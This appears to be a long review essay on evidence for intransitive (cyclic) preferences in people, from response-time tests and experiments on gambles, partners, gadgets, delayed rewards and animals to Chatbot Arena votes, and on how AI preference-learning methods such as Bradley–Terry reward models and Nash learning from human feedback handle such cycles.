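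A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Without the smoothing, the test amounts to sorting a person's answers from fastest to slowest and counting them one by one. It reveals a preference if one option is never behind at any point in the count. Suppose someone answers by tossing a coin, and their speed has nothing to do with the result. With 20 answers, the chance that one of the options is never behind is

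2 × C(20,10) ÷ 2²⁰ = 35%,

where C(20,10) is the number of ways to choose 10 items from 20. With 12 answers the chance is 45%. Smoothing the curves would change these figures somewhat, but a person with no preference at all would still often appear to have one.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that if choices had nothing to do with preferences, the condition would fail, so a noisy experiment would reveal few preferences. This holds for a very large number of answers, but not for 12 or 20. They also call their count of revealed cycles a lower bound on the number of real cycles, which is correct only if the test produces no false cycles.

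False cycles could be common among people who are close to indifferent. If the test's results on three pairs were random, a quarter of the triples it could assess would form cycles. The share would be lower for longer chains. The paper combines chains of different lengths, so its figures of 19.2% and 13.8% can't be compared directly with chance.

Two other results suggest that sampling error is a problem. The test found revealed cycles in all 60 people in the larger experiment, while other methods usually find that many people have no cycles. Either those methods miss many cycles or some of the revealed cycles are false.

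The second result is that the ten most common revealed cycles in the larger experiment all came from one of its two sets of gambles, the one in which the prizes were closer together. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that people accept a series of small trade-offs but reject the same trade-off when it is larger. In the most common cycle, people twice gave up $1.27 of the prize for an extra 1/24 chance of winning, then gave up a 2/24 chance to get the $2.54 back. This explanation is plausible, but people are also nearest to indifference when gambles are close, and sampling error is then most likely to produce false cycles.

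The counts behind this list may also contain a mistake. One loop of five gambles appears twice, once in each direction. Both directions involve the same five pairs, so the test should have been able to assess them in the same number of cases, but the paper reports 84 cases for one direction and 48 for the other.

The online appendix compares the first and second halves of each session to check whether people became less attentive. The results suggest they did not, since the average share of revealed cycles hardly changed, from 12.2% to 14.6% in the brain-scanner experiment and from 19.9% to 18.8% in the larger one. This doesn't show that the cycles are real, because random cycles would also be about equally common in both halves. A better test of that would be whether the particular cycles revealed in a person's first-half answers appear again in the second half.

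### What else response times could reflect

Even with unlimited data, the test depends on the assumption that strength of preference alone determines how long a choice takes. But people also take longer when they are tired, look away or read the question twice. These delays can hide the difference in speed that the test relies on to identify changing rankings.

Suppose Jim's adviser takes a random time between 1 and 3 seconds when the two places are next to each other in her ranking for the day, and between 1 and 2.5 seconds when one is the nearest and the other the furthest. She is still faster on average when her preference is stronger. By 2 seconds, she has chosen A over B on 33% of occasions and B over A on 22%. A is also ahead at every other deadline, and the same holds for B against C and for C against A. The test would reveal a cycle, even though her ranking is transitive every day.

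A 2018 version of *Time Will Tell* addresses random variation in response times and shows that the test can still find a person's preferences if the noise in their felt strength is symmetric. This doesn't help with the adviser, whose felt strengths of 1, 1 and −2 are asymmetric. If the noise is symmetric, the majority choice already matches the person's preference, so with enough data every WST violation would be a real cycle and response times would be unnecessary. They matter when the noise is asymmetric, and unrelated delays can then make the test give the wrong answer.

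The theorem excludes only transitive models in which response time depends on strength of preference in the way it assumes, so the claim that no transitive model can explain a revealed cycle is too broad. The January 2023 abstract by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues limited the claim to random utility models, but the 2024 abstract extends it to "any model using transitive preferences and noisy choices".

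A person might also choose one option faster because they sometimes use a shortcut. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025), in *Noise and Bias*, propose that people mix noisy but careful evaluation with simpler rules that take less effort. Suppose the prizes of five gambles rise from e to a, but a person who thinks carefully always ranks e best, followed by d, c, b and a. Neighbouring gambles look similar, so the person quickly takes the higher prize 70% of the time and thinks carefully only the rest of the time. At every deadline, they are more likely to have chosen the higher prize than the lower one. They always think carefully about e and a, which look different, and choose e. The test would therefore find a cycle even though their careful ranking has none.

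Whether this cycle is real depends on what counts as a preference. The person's choices form a regular cycle that random error can't explain, which may be all an economist needs to know to predict them. But the person also has a ranking, which they would follow if they thought about every choice. Tversky took a similar view of the simple rules his students used.

The model defines preference as the average felt strength and assumes that noise averages zero, so any regular bias, including the shortcut, counts as part of the preference. Woodford (2025), in *Lecture 2*, explains why noise in how people perceive a problem may not average out. Someone who makes the best possible use of imprecise information will generally make estimates that are wrong even on average.

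Such biases can create cycles only if they depend on which options a person is comparing, as they may have done with Tversky's discs. If a person always overvalues one gamble by the same amount, whatever the alternative, their average choices still follow a ranking, though perhaps not the one they would have with perfect perception. *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (Oprea and Woodford, 2026) reviews evidence that seemingly irrelevant features of a choice affect the size of these biases, so biases that depend on the comparison are plausible.

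Defining preference as an average also requires strengths that can be added up across occasions, which an ordinal ranking doesn't provide. The adviser's average strength is zero for every pair, so the model classifies her as indifferent among the three places, although she isn't indifferent on any day. If she felt slightly more strongly on Mondays than on the other days, the model would classify her as preferring A overall, even though her rankings and their frequencies would be the same.

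## Evidence from choices other than money gambles

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from small gambles. Few people care whether their chance of winning $5 is 7/24 or 8/24, so cycles among such gambles may be weak evidence of how people choose partners, products or medical treatments. People may have firmer preferences about these things, which would make cycles rarer. But the options also tend to differ in more ways, which gives cycles more chances to arise. Researchers have run fewer experiments on such choices, and in several of them each person made each choice only once, so error could explain their results.

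### Partners

The best-known example is older than Tversky's experiments. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
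| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Suppose X, Y and Z are potential partners. X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. Someone who always chooses the partner who is better on most attributes will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. This is the Condorcet paradox with attributes in place of voters. A person who follows this rule never has a ranking of the three, not even one that changes from day to day.

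Seventeen of the 62 students (27%) made these three choices. Of the others, 21 had the ranking X, Y, Z; 12 had Y, Z, X; and 7 had Y, X, Z. The group chose X over Y by 39 to 23, Y over Z by 57 to 5, and Z over X by 33 to 29. Given these counts, at most one student could have had the reverse cycle.

May argued that people who judge by many criteria will have circular preferences, and that utility theory therefore cannot describe their preferences even approximately in many economic situations. The experiment is too weak to support this, because each student judged each pair only once. Suppose three quarters of the students had the ranking X, Y, Z and the rest had Y, Z, X. If they mistakenly chose against their own ranking 17% of the time between X and Y, 34% between X and Z, and never between Y and Z, about 15 of the 62 would give the predicted cycle and none would give the reverse. An error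 rate of 34% is high, but May could not have ruled it out without asking the students to judge the same pairs again.

Wang, He and He (2021), in *Transitive mate preferences*, had people choose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners, for both short-term and long-term relationships. They compared four transitive models with four that allow cycles, and all four transitive models did better overall. A transitive model also best fit most individuals' choices, which rarely showed cycles.

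The best model, which was also the strictest, requires strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if a person usually chooses x over y and y over z, they choose x over z at least as often as they make either of the other two choices. We would expect this if people ranked the partners and found it easier to choose between those further apart in the ranking. The result is much better evidence about individuals than May's, though it doesn't rule out cycles among partners designed to produce them, as May's were.

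### Consumer goods and health

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) reports five experiments with small gadgets, including a key chain that records speech and a pen containing a radio. Participants studied eight or ten gadgets and then chose once between every pair. In four of the experiments, they had a chance to win a gadget they had chosen.

Cycles were much rarer than they would be if people answered at random. Eight gadgets form 56 triples, and random answers would make 14 of them cyclic on average. The MIT students who saw eight gadgets averaged between 0.4 and 1.9 cyclic triples, depending on the condition. With ten gadgets, random answers would produce 30 cyclic triples on average, while the group averages ranged from 1.1 to 6.3.

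A few mistakes could account for these numbers. If someone has a ranking but chooses against it once, between two gadgets four places apart, that error creates three cyclic triples. Lee and colleagues themselves treated cycles as a measure of noise and studied what made them more or less common. In one experiment, people who chose between pictures of the gadgets averaged 2.7 cyclic triples, while those who saw only names averaged 4.6. In another, students who had to remember a ten-digit number while choosing averaged 0.7, and those who had to remember three digits averaged 1.9.

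Lee and colleagues concluded that people choose more consistently when they rely more on their emotions. Whatever the explanation, the gadgets were the same in each condition, so at least some of the cycles probably didn't come from lasting preferences among them. But because no participant judged the same pair twice, the experiments can't show whether a few participants had preferences that really were cyclic.

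Regenwetter and colleagues dealt with error better in their 2011 replication by asking about each pair of options 20 times, whereas Tversky asked about each pair of college applicants only three times. They found no significant violations of the mixture model when the prizes were goods instead of cash, though the choices were still between gambles.

Schmidt and Stolpe, in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, tested whether the cycles reported for money gambles also appear when people evaluate states of health. They designed their experiment to allow for errors and found neither substantial nor systematic violations of transitivity.

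### Delayed rewards

Choices between delayed payments can produce the same kind of cycle as Tversky's gambles, with delay in place of probability. Suppose someone chooses the larger payment if the difference is more than $2 and otherwise chooses the earlier one. They choose $10 in one week over $12 in three weeks, and $12 in three weeks over $14 in five weeks, but they choose $14 in five weeks over $10 in one week.

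In *Intransitive intertemporal choice*, Roelofsma and Read (2000) reported cycles in choices among delayed rewards and argued that a lexicographic semiorder best explained them. They thought that people without cycles either always took the earlier reward or discounted later rewards at a consistent rate. But Tsai and Böckenholt (2006) fitted a probabilistic model to the same data, and their estimated choice probabilities satisfied weak stochastic transitivity (WST).

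Regenwetter, Cavagnaro and colleagues then ran a much larger test, reported in *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice* (2018). They asked 61 people in Illinois and Berlin to choose 20 times between each pair of payments in six sets, one of which used options like those of Roelofsma and Read. Each person made about 2,000 choices, including fillers, with at least 95 other questions between repetitions of a question. One of each person's choices determined a real payment.

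The researchers compared 20 transitive models with an unconstrained model that allows any choice probabilities. The transitive models differed in whether they assumed that people made errors, changed their rankings, or did both. In 358 of the 366 combinations of person and payment set, at least one transitive model did better than the unconstrained model. The other eight combinations are possible violations of transitivity, and they came from at most six people. Six of the eight occurred in one payment set, which was not the set based on Roelofsma and Read's options.

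This is strong evidence against large, regular cycles in most of these people, but weaker evidence against mild ones. The comparison included no model with cycles, and such a model might have outperformed the transitive ones for some participants, as it did for some people choosing between Tversky's gambles. The payments may also have been too easy to rank. In 264 of the 366 cases, the best model had the person preferring the larger payment however long the wait, and someone who looks only at the amount cannot show a cycle.

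Answering so many questions could also have led people to use a simple rule. To check this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which another 64 people saw the same pairs but answered each question only once. The pooled choices favoured much the same models as before, so repetition probably didn't create the pattern. But one answer per pair isn't enough to show whether any individual's preferences formed a cycle.

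### Animals

The strongest evidence of this kind outside humans comes from Waite's 2001 study of gray jays. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2011 and found that four of the 12 birds significantly violated the mixture model. If all 12 had followed the model, the chance of four or more failing the test at the 5% level would be at most about 0.2%. Waite tested each bird many times and did not select birds for showing cycles, so changing rankings can't explain the result, though unusually frequent errors on some pairs might.

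In 1994, Shafir reported intransitive choices by foraging honey bees. Regenwetter and colleagues object that both Shafir and Waite ran a separate statistical test on each pair of options, which makes false positives more likely, and looked for only one of the possible cycles. They reanalysed Waite's data on jays but not Shafir's on bees, so the evidence on bees is less certain.

But animals don't always choose intransitively. Dechaume-Moncharmont et al. (2013) found that 90% of female cichlid fish made transitive choices among three males, compared with the 75% that random choices would produce. The females tended to prefer males about a third larger than themselves, which gives each female a ranking of males.

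### Votes on chatbot answers

AI companies use people's choices between pairs of answers to train and compare language models. One large public collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a score sᵢ and assumes that

ln[P(i beats j) ÷ P(j beats i)] = sᵢ − sⱼ.

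Many developers fit the same formula to human votes when they train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during its training.

Under this formula, the odds multiply. If model A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. A should therefore beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. If A wins only 60% of votes against C, no set of scores fits exactly, even though the majority votes still follow the ranking A, B, C.

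Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, measured departures from this rule in 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no scores could reproduce it, whereas sampling error alone would produce an average of 2.5% (p = .008). The cyclic part includes departures as mild as A's 60% against C in the example, so the 4.2% is not the share of voters who had cycles, and it does not show that any majority votes formed one.

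Such departures can still distort a leaderboard. In a case Xing describes, A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. The majority results give the ranking A, B, C. But if each pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model puts B first, because B's average share of the vote is 64% and A's is 60%.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million votes on 129 models and found that votes between closely related models are more one-sided than the models' scores predict. For example, the larger version of Llama 3 beats the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models imply 60.3%. One explanation is that people compare similar models on the few details that differ.

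Bakshi and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the score gap by a larger number when the two models are related. The multiplier is always positive, so the model with the higher score still wins most votes and the majorities can't form a cycle. More flexible statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes hardly any better. So the one-score rule is wrong for some pairs, but there is little sign that majority cycles are the reason.

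Some observed majority preferences do not follow a single ranking. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beats every other selected model in one set of Arena votes, but that the votes do not give a consistent order for all the models. Even a clear cycle in such data would not show that any individual voter has intransitive preferences, because majority preferences can form a cycle when every voter has a consistent ranking (the Condorcet paradox).

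The voting data also combine different questions. A person might like one model's code, another's essays and a third's medical advice, so their votes could form a cycle across questions even if they could rank the answers within each question. Xing warns that combining voters and questions can produce cyclic patterns. Combining votes can also hide real cycles. If half of all voters had one cycle and half had its reverse, every pair of models would split the vote evenly.

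To find out whether individuals have cyclic preferences, researchers would have to show the same person three answers to the same question, ask them to choose between every pair, and repeat the choices. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does something similar with AI models that judge other models' answers, by comparing all three pairs on the same instruction. It reports cycles in the AI judges' choices, but this doesn't show that the people whose preferences they are supposed to predict have cycles too.

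### Which findings apply to individuals

Only the studies of delayed payments and romantic partners tested people well enough to support claims about individuals, and in both, most people seem to have a ranking of the options. The evidence on health also suggests this, but it is narrower. May's experiment and the gadget studies can't distinguish cyclic preferences from error, and Arena votes can't show what any individual prefers. None of these studies covers moral or political choices.

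The most thorough experiment, on delayed payments, tested a kind of choice in which cycles were relatively unlikely. The payments had only two attributes, and most participants seem to have used just one. May's rule can produce cycles only when there are at least three attributes. Cycles are also harder to avoid with three or more attributes in Tversky's additive difference model. Avoiding them then requires every difference function to be a straight line, whereas with two attributes the functions only need to have the same shape.

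Important choices are also harder to test by repetition. An experimenter can hide a repeated gamble among hundreds of similar ones, but people are likely to remember what they said about a moral dilemma or a possible spouse. They may then repeat their earlier answer to appear consistent, which would make their error rate look lower than it is.

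## What the evidence implies for whether a person has a ranking

Defenders of transitivity have shown that most people's choices could come from rankings, but not that each person has one ranking, which an AI needs to match its principal's preferences. The evidence leaves three descriptions of a person open: one stable ranking with errors, a set of rankings that changes, and stable preferences that contain cycles.

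### Three descriptions of a person

If a person has one ranking but makes errors, an AI can find the ranking by repeating its questions. Suppose the person errs on 20% of answers. The AI will be wrong about a given pair 20% of the time if it asks once, 10% if it asks three times and goes by the majority, and 2% if it asks nine times. This works only if the errors are independent. Someone who always misjudges a disc in the same way will repeat the error however often the AI asks.

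A person who fits the mixture model has a transitive ranking at every moment, but that ranking can change, so there may be no single ranking that describes them over a month.

Jim's adviser is such a person. Suppose an AI assistant books her meeting places and has only a record of how often she chose each place over each of the others. For any pair, it does best to follow her more frequent choice, which is what she wants two thirds of the time. But the assistant's choices then form a cycle. If it has booked the alumni centre and someone offers the coffee shop, it switches. It will then switch from the coffee shop to the library, and from the library back to the alumni centre.

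A fixed ranking would stop the assistant from cycling among the three places, but it would match her choices less often. Any ranking of the three contradicts her majority choice on at least one pair, so it matches her choices at most 56% of the time on average. An assistant that knew where she had just taught would match them every time. For people like her, an AI should therefore try to learn what their rankings depend on.

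Choice proportions are a poor guide to whether a person has a ranking, because they don't even show how often the person has each possible ranking. Suppose Rosa ranks three films A, B, C on half of all evenings and C, B, A on the rest, while Sam ranks them B, A, C on half and C, A, B on the rest. From any pair, both choose each film half the time. But B is never Rosa's favourite, and A is never Sam's. An AI that has to pick one film out of the three would need to ask for a whole ranking, or ask about all three pairs on the same evening.

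Even an AI that knows all of a person's rankings may have to make one choice that covers many moments. If Jim's adviser wants a single meeting place for the whole term, a majority vote among her rankings from different days gives a cycle. She would have to say how much the distance bothers her each day, because an ordinal ranking doesn't include that information.

If a person has a stable cycle, as Birnbaum's participant S12 seemed to, they have no ranking of the options in it. An AI could still predict S12's choice from any pair. But if all three gambles were available, S12 would prefer one of the others to whichever gamble the AI picked. Such people seem to be a minority, perhaps one in five of those in the model comparisons.

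### How far a cycle spreads

A person can have a cycle among a few options and still rank everything else. Tversky's five gambles have expected values between $1.46 and $1.83. Someone with a cycle among them will presumably still prefer a gift of $50 to any of the gambles, and any of the gambles to a fine of $10.

The same is true of some much closer options. A 12/24 chance of $5.25 is better than each of the five gambles in both probability and payoff, and a 6/24 chance of $3.75 is worse in both. Under a lexicographic semiorder, or any additive difference model with these two attributes, a person ranks the better gamble above all five and the worse one below them. Their preferences then form three tiers, with the cycle in the middle tier.

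If a person's preferences are complete, the options always fall into ranked tiers. Two options belong in the same tier if a chain of preferences leads from each to the other, with a tie counting as a link in both directions. The person prefers everything in a higher tier to everything in a lower one.

To see why, suppose x and x′ share one tier and y and y′ share another, and the person prefers x to y but y′ to x′. A chain then leads from x to y, from y to y′, from y′ to x′ and from x′ back to x. That would put all four options in the same tier, which contradicts the assumption that the two pairs are in different tiers. For the same reason, the tiers can't form a cycle. Without completeness, preferences between tiers still can't conflict, but some pairs of tiers may be unordered.

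The size of the tiers matters, and a single preference can change it greatly. In Regenwetter and colleagues' example, a person choosing among 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, always prefers the higher number with one exception. If the exception is that they prefer 0 to 2, then 0, 1 and 2 share a tier and each of the other 99 options has its own. If they instead prefer 0 to 101, all 102 options fall into one tier, because they still prefer 101 to every option in between and each of those to 0. An AI that grouped options into tiers could therefore lose an entire ranking because of one wrong answer, so it should repeat questions about options that seem far apart.

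A series of small steps can also link many options in one cycle. Tversky's car buyer accepts each extra in turn but prefers the basic car to the one with all the extras, so every version of the car is in the same tier.

A lexicographic semiorder can have the same effect. Suppose Tversky's series continued past gamble e, with the chance of winning rising by 1/24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step, until it reached a certain 75 cents. For someone who ignores differences in probability of up to two steps, all 18 options would be in one tier, including the certain 75 cents and gambles with an expected value of about $1.90. People might well abandon the rule before then, but we can't tell where from a series of five gambles.

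When tiers are narrow, an AI can use them almost as well as a ranking, because it can rule out everything below the highest available tier. The person's preferences don't single out a best option within that tier, but this matters little if the options differ by only 37 cents in expected value. It could matter a great deal for a choice as important as marriage. If a student in May's experiment really had a cycle among the three marriage partners, their preferences wouldn't settle which one to marry.

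### What people do when they see their own cycles

An AI could also show its principal the cycle and ask them to reconsider. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind from MacCrimmon's *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (1968). MacCrimmon gave people decisions designed to make them violate principles of rational choice, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Tversky's evidence that people tend to remove their own cycles came from MacCrimmon's 1965 dissertation on business executives.

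Bayle, Dubois and Varaine write in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026) that these early studies had small samples and weak or no incentives, and that experimenters often guided the revisions. Nielsen and Rehbeck instead paid participants according to their answers and let them revise however they liked.

Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw rules illustrated with coloured circles, which stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Under the transitivity rule, anyone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to make the choice themselves. Of the participants, 83% accepted the transitivity rule, while only 11% accepted the opposite rule, which would give them C over A. This suggests that most participants weren't simply agreeing to whatever the experimenters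 offered.

Participants then chose between real lotteries. Of those who had accepted transitivity, 43% violated it at least once. Across all six standard rules in the experiment, people who had accepted a rule were no less likely to violate it than people who hadn't.

Finally, the experimenters showed each participant the rule next to the choices that broke it. The participant could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do neither. The table shows what the participants did.

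| Response | Transitivity (41 violations) | Opposite rule (22 violations) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Gave up the rule | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 17% | 23% |
| Did both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule | 12% | 27% |

People corrected about two thirds of their violations of transitivity, and very rarely gave up transitivity instead. But many of these violations may have been simple errors. In a separate test, 46% of those who agreed that they should always choose the same option from the same pair failed to do so at least once.

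Bayle and colleagues add that in two of the three sets of lotteries that tested transitivity, one lottery was probably the obvious best choice, with a higher expected value and less risk. Anyone whose choices formed a cycle there was probably not paying attention, and could easily see the mistake afterwards. The result is therefore weak evidence about what people with stable cycles would do.

Bayle and colleagues also reanalysed the data to account for several answers coming from the same person. For four of the six rules, people were not significantly more likely to correct violations of the rule than violations of its opposite. The exceptions were transitivity and a rule that adding a third option should not change which of two options a person chooses.

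They then tested that other rule online with 451 people. Participants again corrected more violations of the rule than of its opposite, but the average correction rate was 21%, compared with 71% in the original laboratory data. They did not repeat the transitivity test, because too few people accept and then violate its opposite to allow a comparison. If the correction rate for transitivity fell as sharply online, participants would leave most violations uncorrected.

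The evidence is also sparse. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments since 2010 have tested whether people break rules like transitivity by mistake or on purpose.

### Was the ranking there before?

When someone removes a cycle, the ranking they end up with may have been there all along, hidden by an error, or they may have created it to be consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original choice as a mistake in both cases, because the person no longer stands by it. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, similarly treat revised choices as a better measure of what people prefer. In a survey about hypothetical retirement investments, they showed people choices that conflicted with expected utility theory and let them reconsider.

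Transitivity alone doesn't tell a person which answer to change. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can remove the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences:

- Reversing C over A gives the ranking A, B, C.
- Reversing A over B gives the ranking B, C, A.
- Reversing B over C gives the ranking C, A, B.

Each of these rankings puts a different option first. They are also the three rankings that Jim's adviser moves among.

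This suggests a way to test whether the ranking existed before the person revised their answers. If they had one ranking and made an error, they should reverse the same answer each time, regardless of the order in which the experimenter presents the three choices. If they reverse a different answer a week later, or whichever one the experimenter mentions last, they probably created the ranking while revising. Nielsen and Rehbeck say their experiment was not designed for a detailed comparison of original and revised choices.

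Some of their other results suggest that a rule can settle choices people find difficult. One participant wrote that their inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that they had changed all of them to match the rule.

An online experiment studied independence, a rule about mixing lotteries. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of cases and gave up the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices to fit it in 27% of cases and gave it up in 30%. Some people may therefore have been deferring to the rule instead of discovering what they preferred.

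Researchers also disagree about the broader question of whether experiments measure stable preferences with some noise or whether people construct preferences as they answer. Many psychologists have taken preference reversals between choosing and pricing as evidence that people construct their preferences. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) tested whether stable preferences and noise could explain such reversals, using two datasets with 747 experiments in total.

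When O'Donoghue and colleagues looked only at group totals, 80% to 90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences. One of the collections also linked each person's choices to their valuations. Using these links, and assuming that preferences and noise were normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the 84 groups of data they analysed. They did not study cycles, but their results are a reason not to assume that every person has a fixed ranking that better measurement would reveal.

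Whether a person already has a ranking matters because an AI can infer an existing ranking from their past choices. If the person creates the ranking only when they reflect, the AI has to ask them, and how it asks may affect the answer. An AI that points out a cycle in the person's preferences and suggests which preference to reverse has partly chosen the ranking it then tries to match.

### The money pump

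The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange any option for one they prefer. They start with A and pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. They now have A again and are $3 poorer.

The money-pump argument gives people a reason not to have cyclic preferences, but it is not evidence that they don't have them. A person might notice the loss after one round of trades and refuse to continue. This would show that they can avoid exploitation, not that they had a ranking to begin with.

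People whose rankings change can lose money in the same way. Suppose Jim's adviser has booked the coffee shop for one meeting next month, and pays to move the booking whenever she would rather meet somewhere else. She moves it to the alumni centre on Monday, to the library on Wednesday and back to the coffee shop on Friday. She has paid three times to end up with her original booking, although she had a ranking every day. If each payment had been for a meeting that same day, she would have got what she wanted each time.

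Tversky also points out a problem that doesn't involve payments. If someone selects an applicant through a series of paired comparisons, cyclic preferences can make the result depend on the order. With the cycle above, the applicant who enters last always wins: A beats B but loses to C, B beats C but loses to A, and C beats A but loses to B. If an AI with cyclic preferences compared products this way for its principal, anyone who set the order could determine what it bought.

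An AI may therefore need to act on a ranking even if its principal doesn't have one, especially when it trades with others on the principal's behalf. The money-pump argument doesn't determine which ranking the AI should use.

### How alignment methods treat transitivity

Many alignment methods treat a person's choices as noisy evidence of a reward function, which gives every outcome a number and so ranks them all. In 2017, for example, Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. They fitted a reward function using the Bradley–Terry formula and assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time. This model suits a person who has one ranking and sometimes makes errors.

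The method also produces scores for people who don't fit that description. If someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, and every pair comes up equally often, each option wins half its comparisons. All three then get the same score, so the model would treat both Jim's adviser and a person with a stable cycle as indifferent. A developer could detect the problem by comparing the model's predictions with the actual choices, but not from the scores alone.

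In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a more general version of the adviser's case, in which people's choices depend on circumstances that the model can't observe. They proposed estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. Developers can treat a wide range as a warning that something unobserved is affecting the choices.

Other researchers have dropped the assumption that every option has its own score. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model takes two answers and predicts how often people would prefer one to the other. These predictions can form a cycle. The aim is to train a chatbot to give a mix of answers that no alternative beats more than half the time.

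For the two-thirds cycle, the solution is to pick each option a third of the time. Against someone who always picks A, this mix ties when it picks A, wins a third of the time when it picks B, and wins two thirds of the time when it picks C. If a tie counts as half a win, the average is one half, and the same holds against B and C. Options below the top tier are never part of the solution, because every option in the top tier beats them.

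This method gives a definite answer when preferences are cyclic, but it would work badly for Jim's adviser, because a place picked at random is the nearest only a third of the time. Allowing for cycles hardly improved predictions of Chatbot Arena votes. But those votes came from many people, so the result doesn't show whether allowing for cycles would help an AI that serves one person.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 against making AI systems match people's preferences, because preferences fail to capture much of what people value and rational people need not have complete preferences. They proposed that AI systems instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected could agree on. An AI tutor, for example, would try to teach well rather than match the student's ranking of possible lessons.

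A cycle in the student's preferences would then matter less. But the tutor would still have to choose between lessons, and judging them by several criteria can produce cycles too. If the tutor always chose the lesson that was better on most of three criteria, it would be using the rule that can lead to cycles among May's marriage partners.
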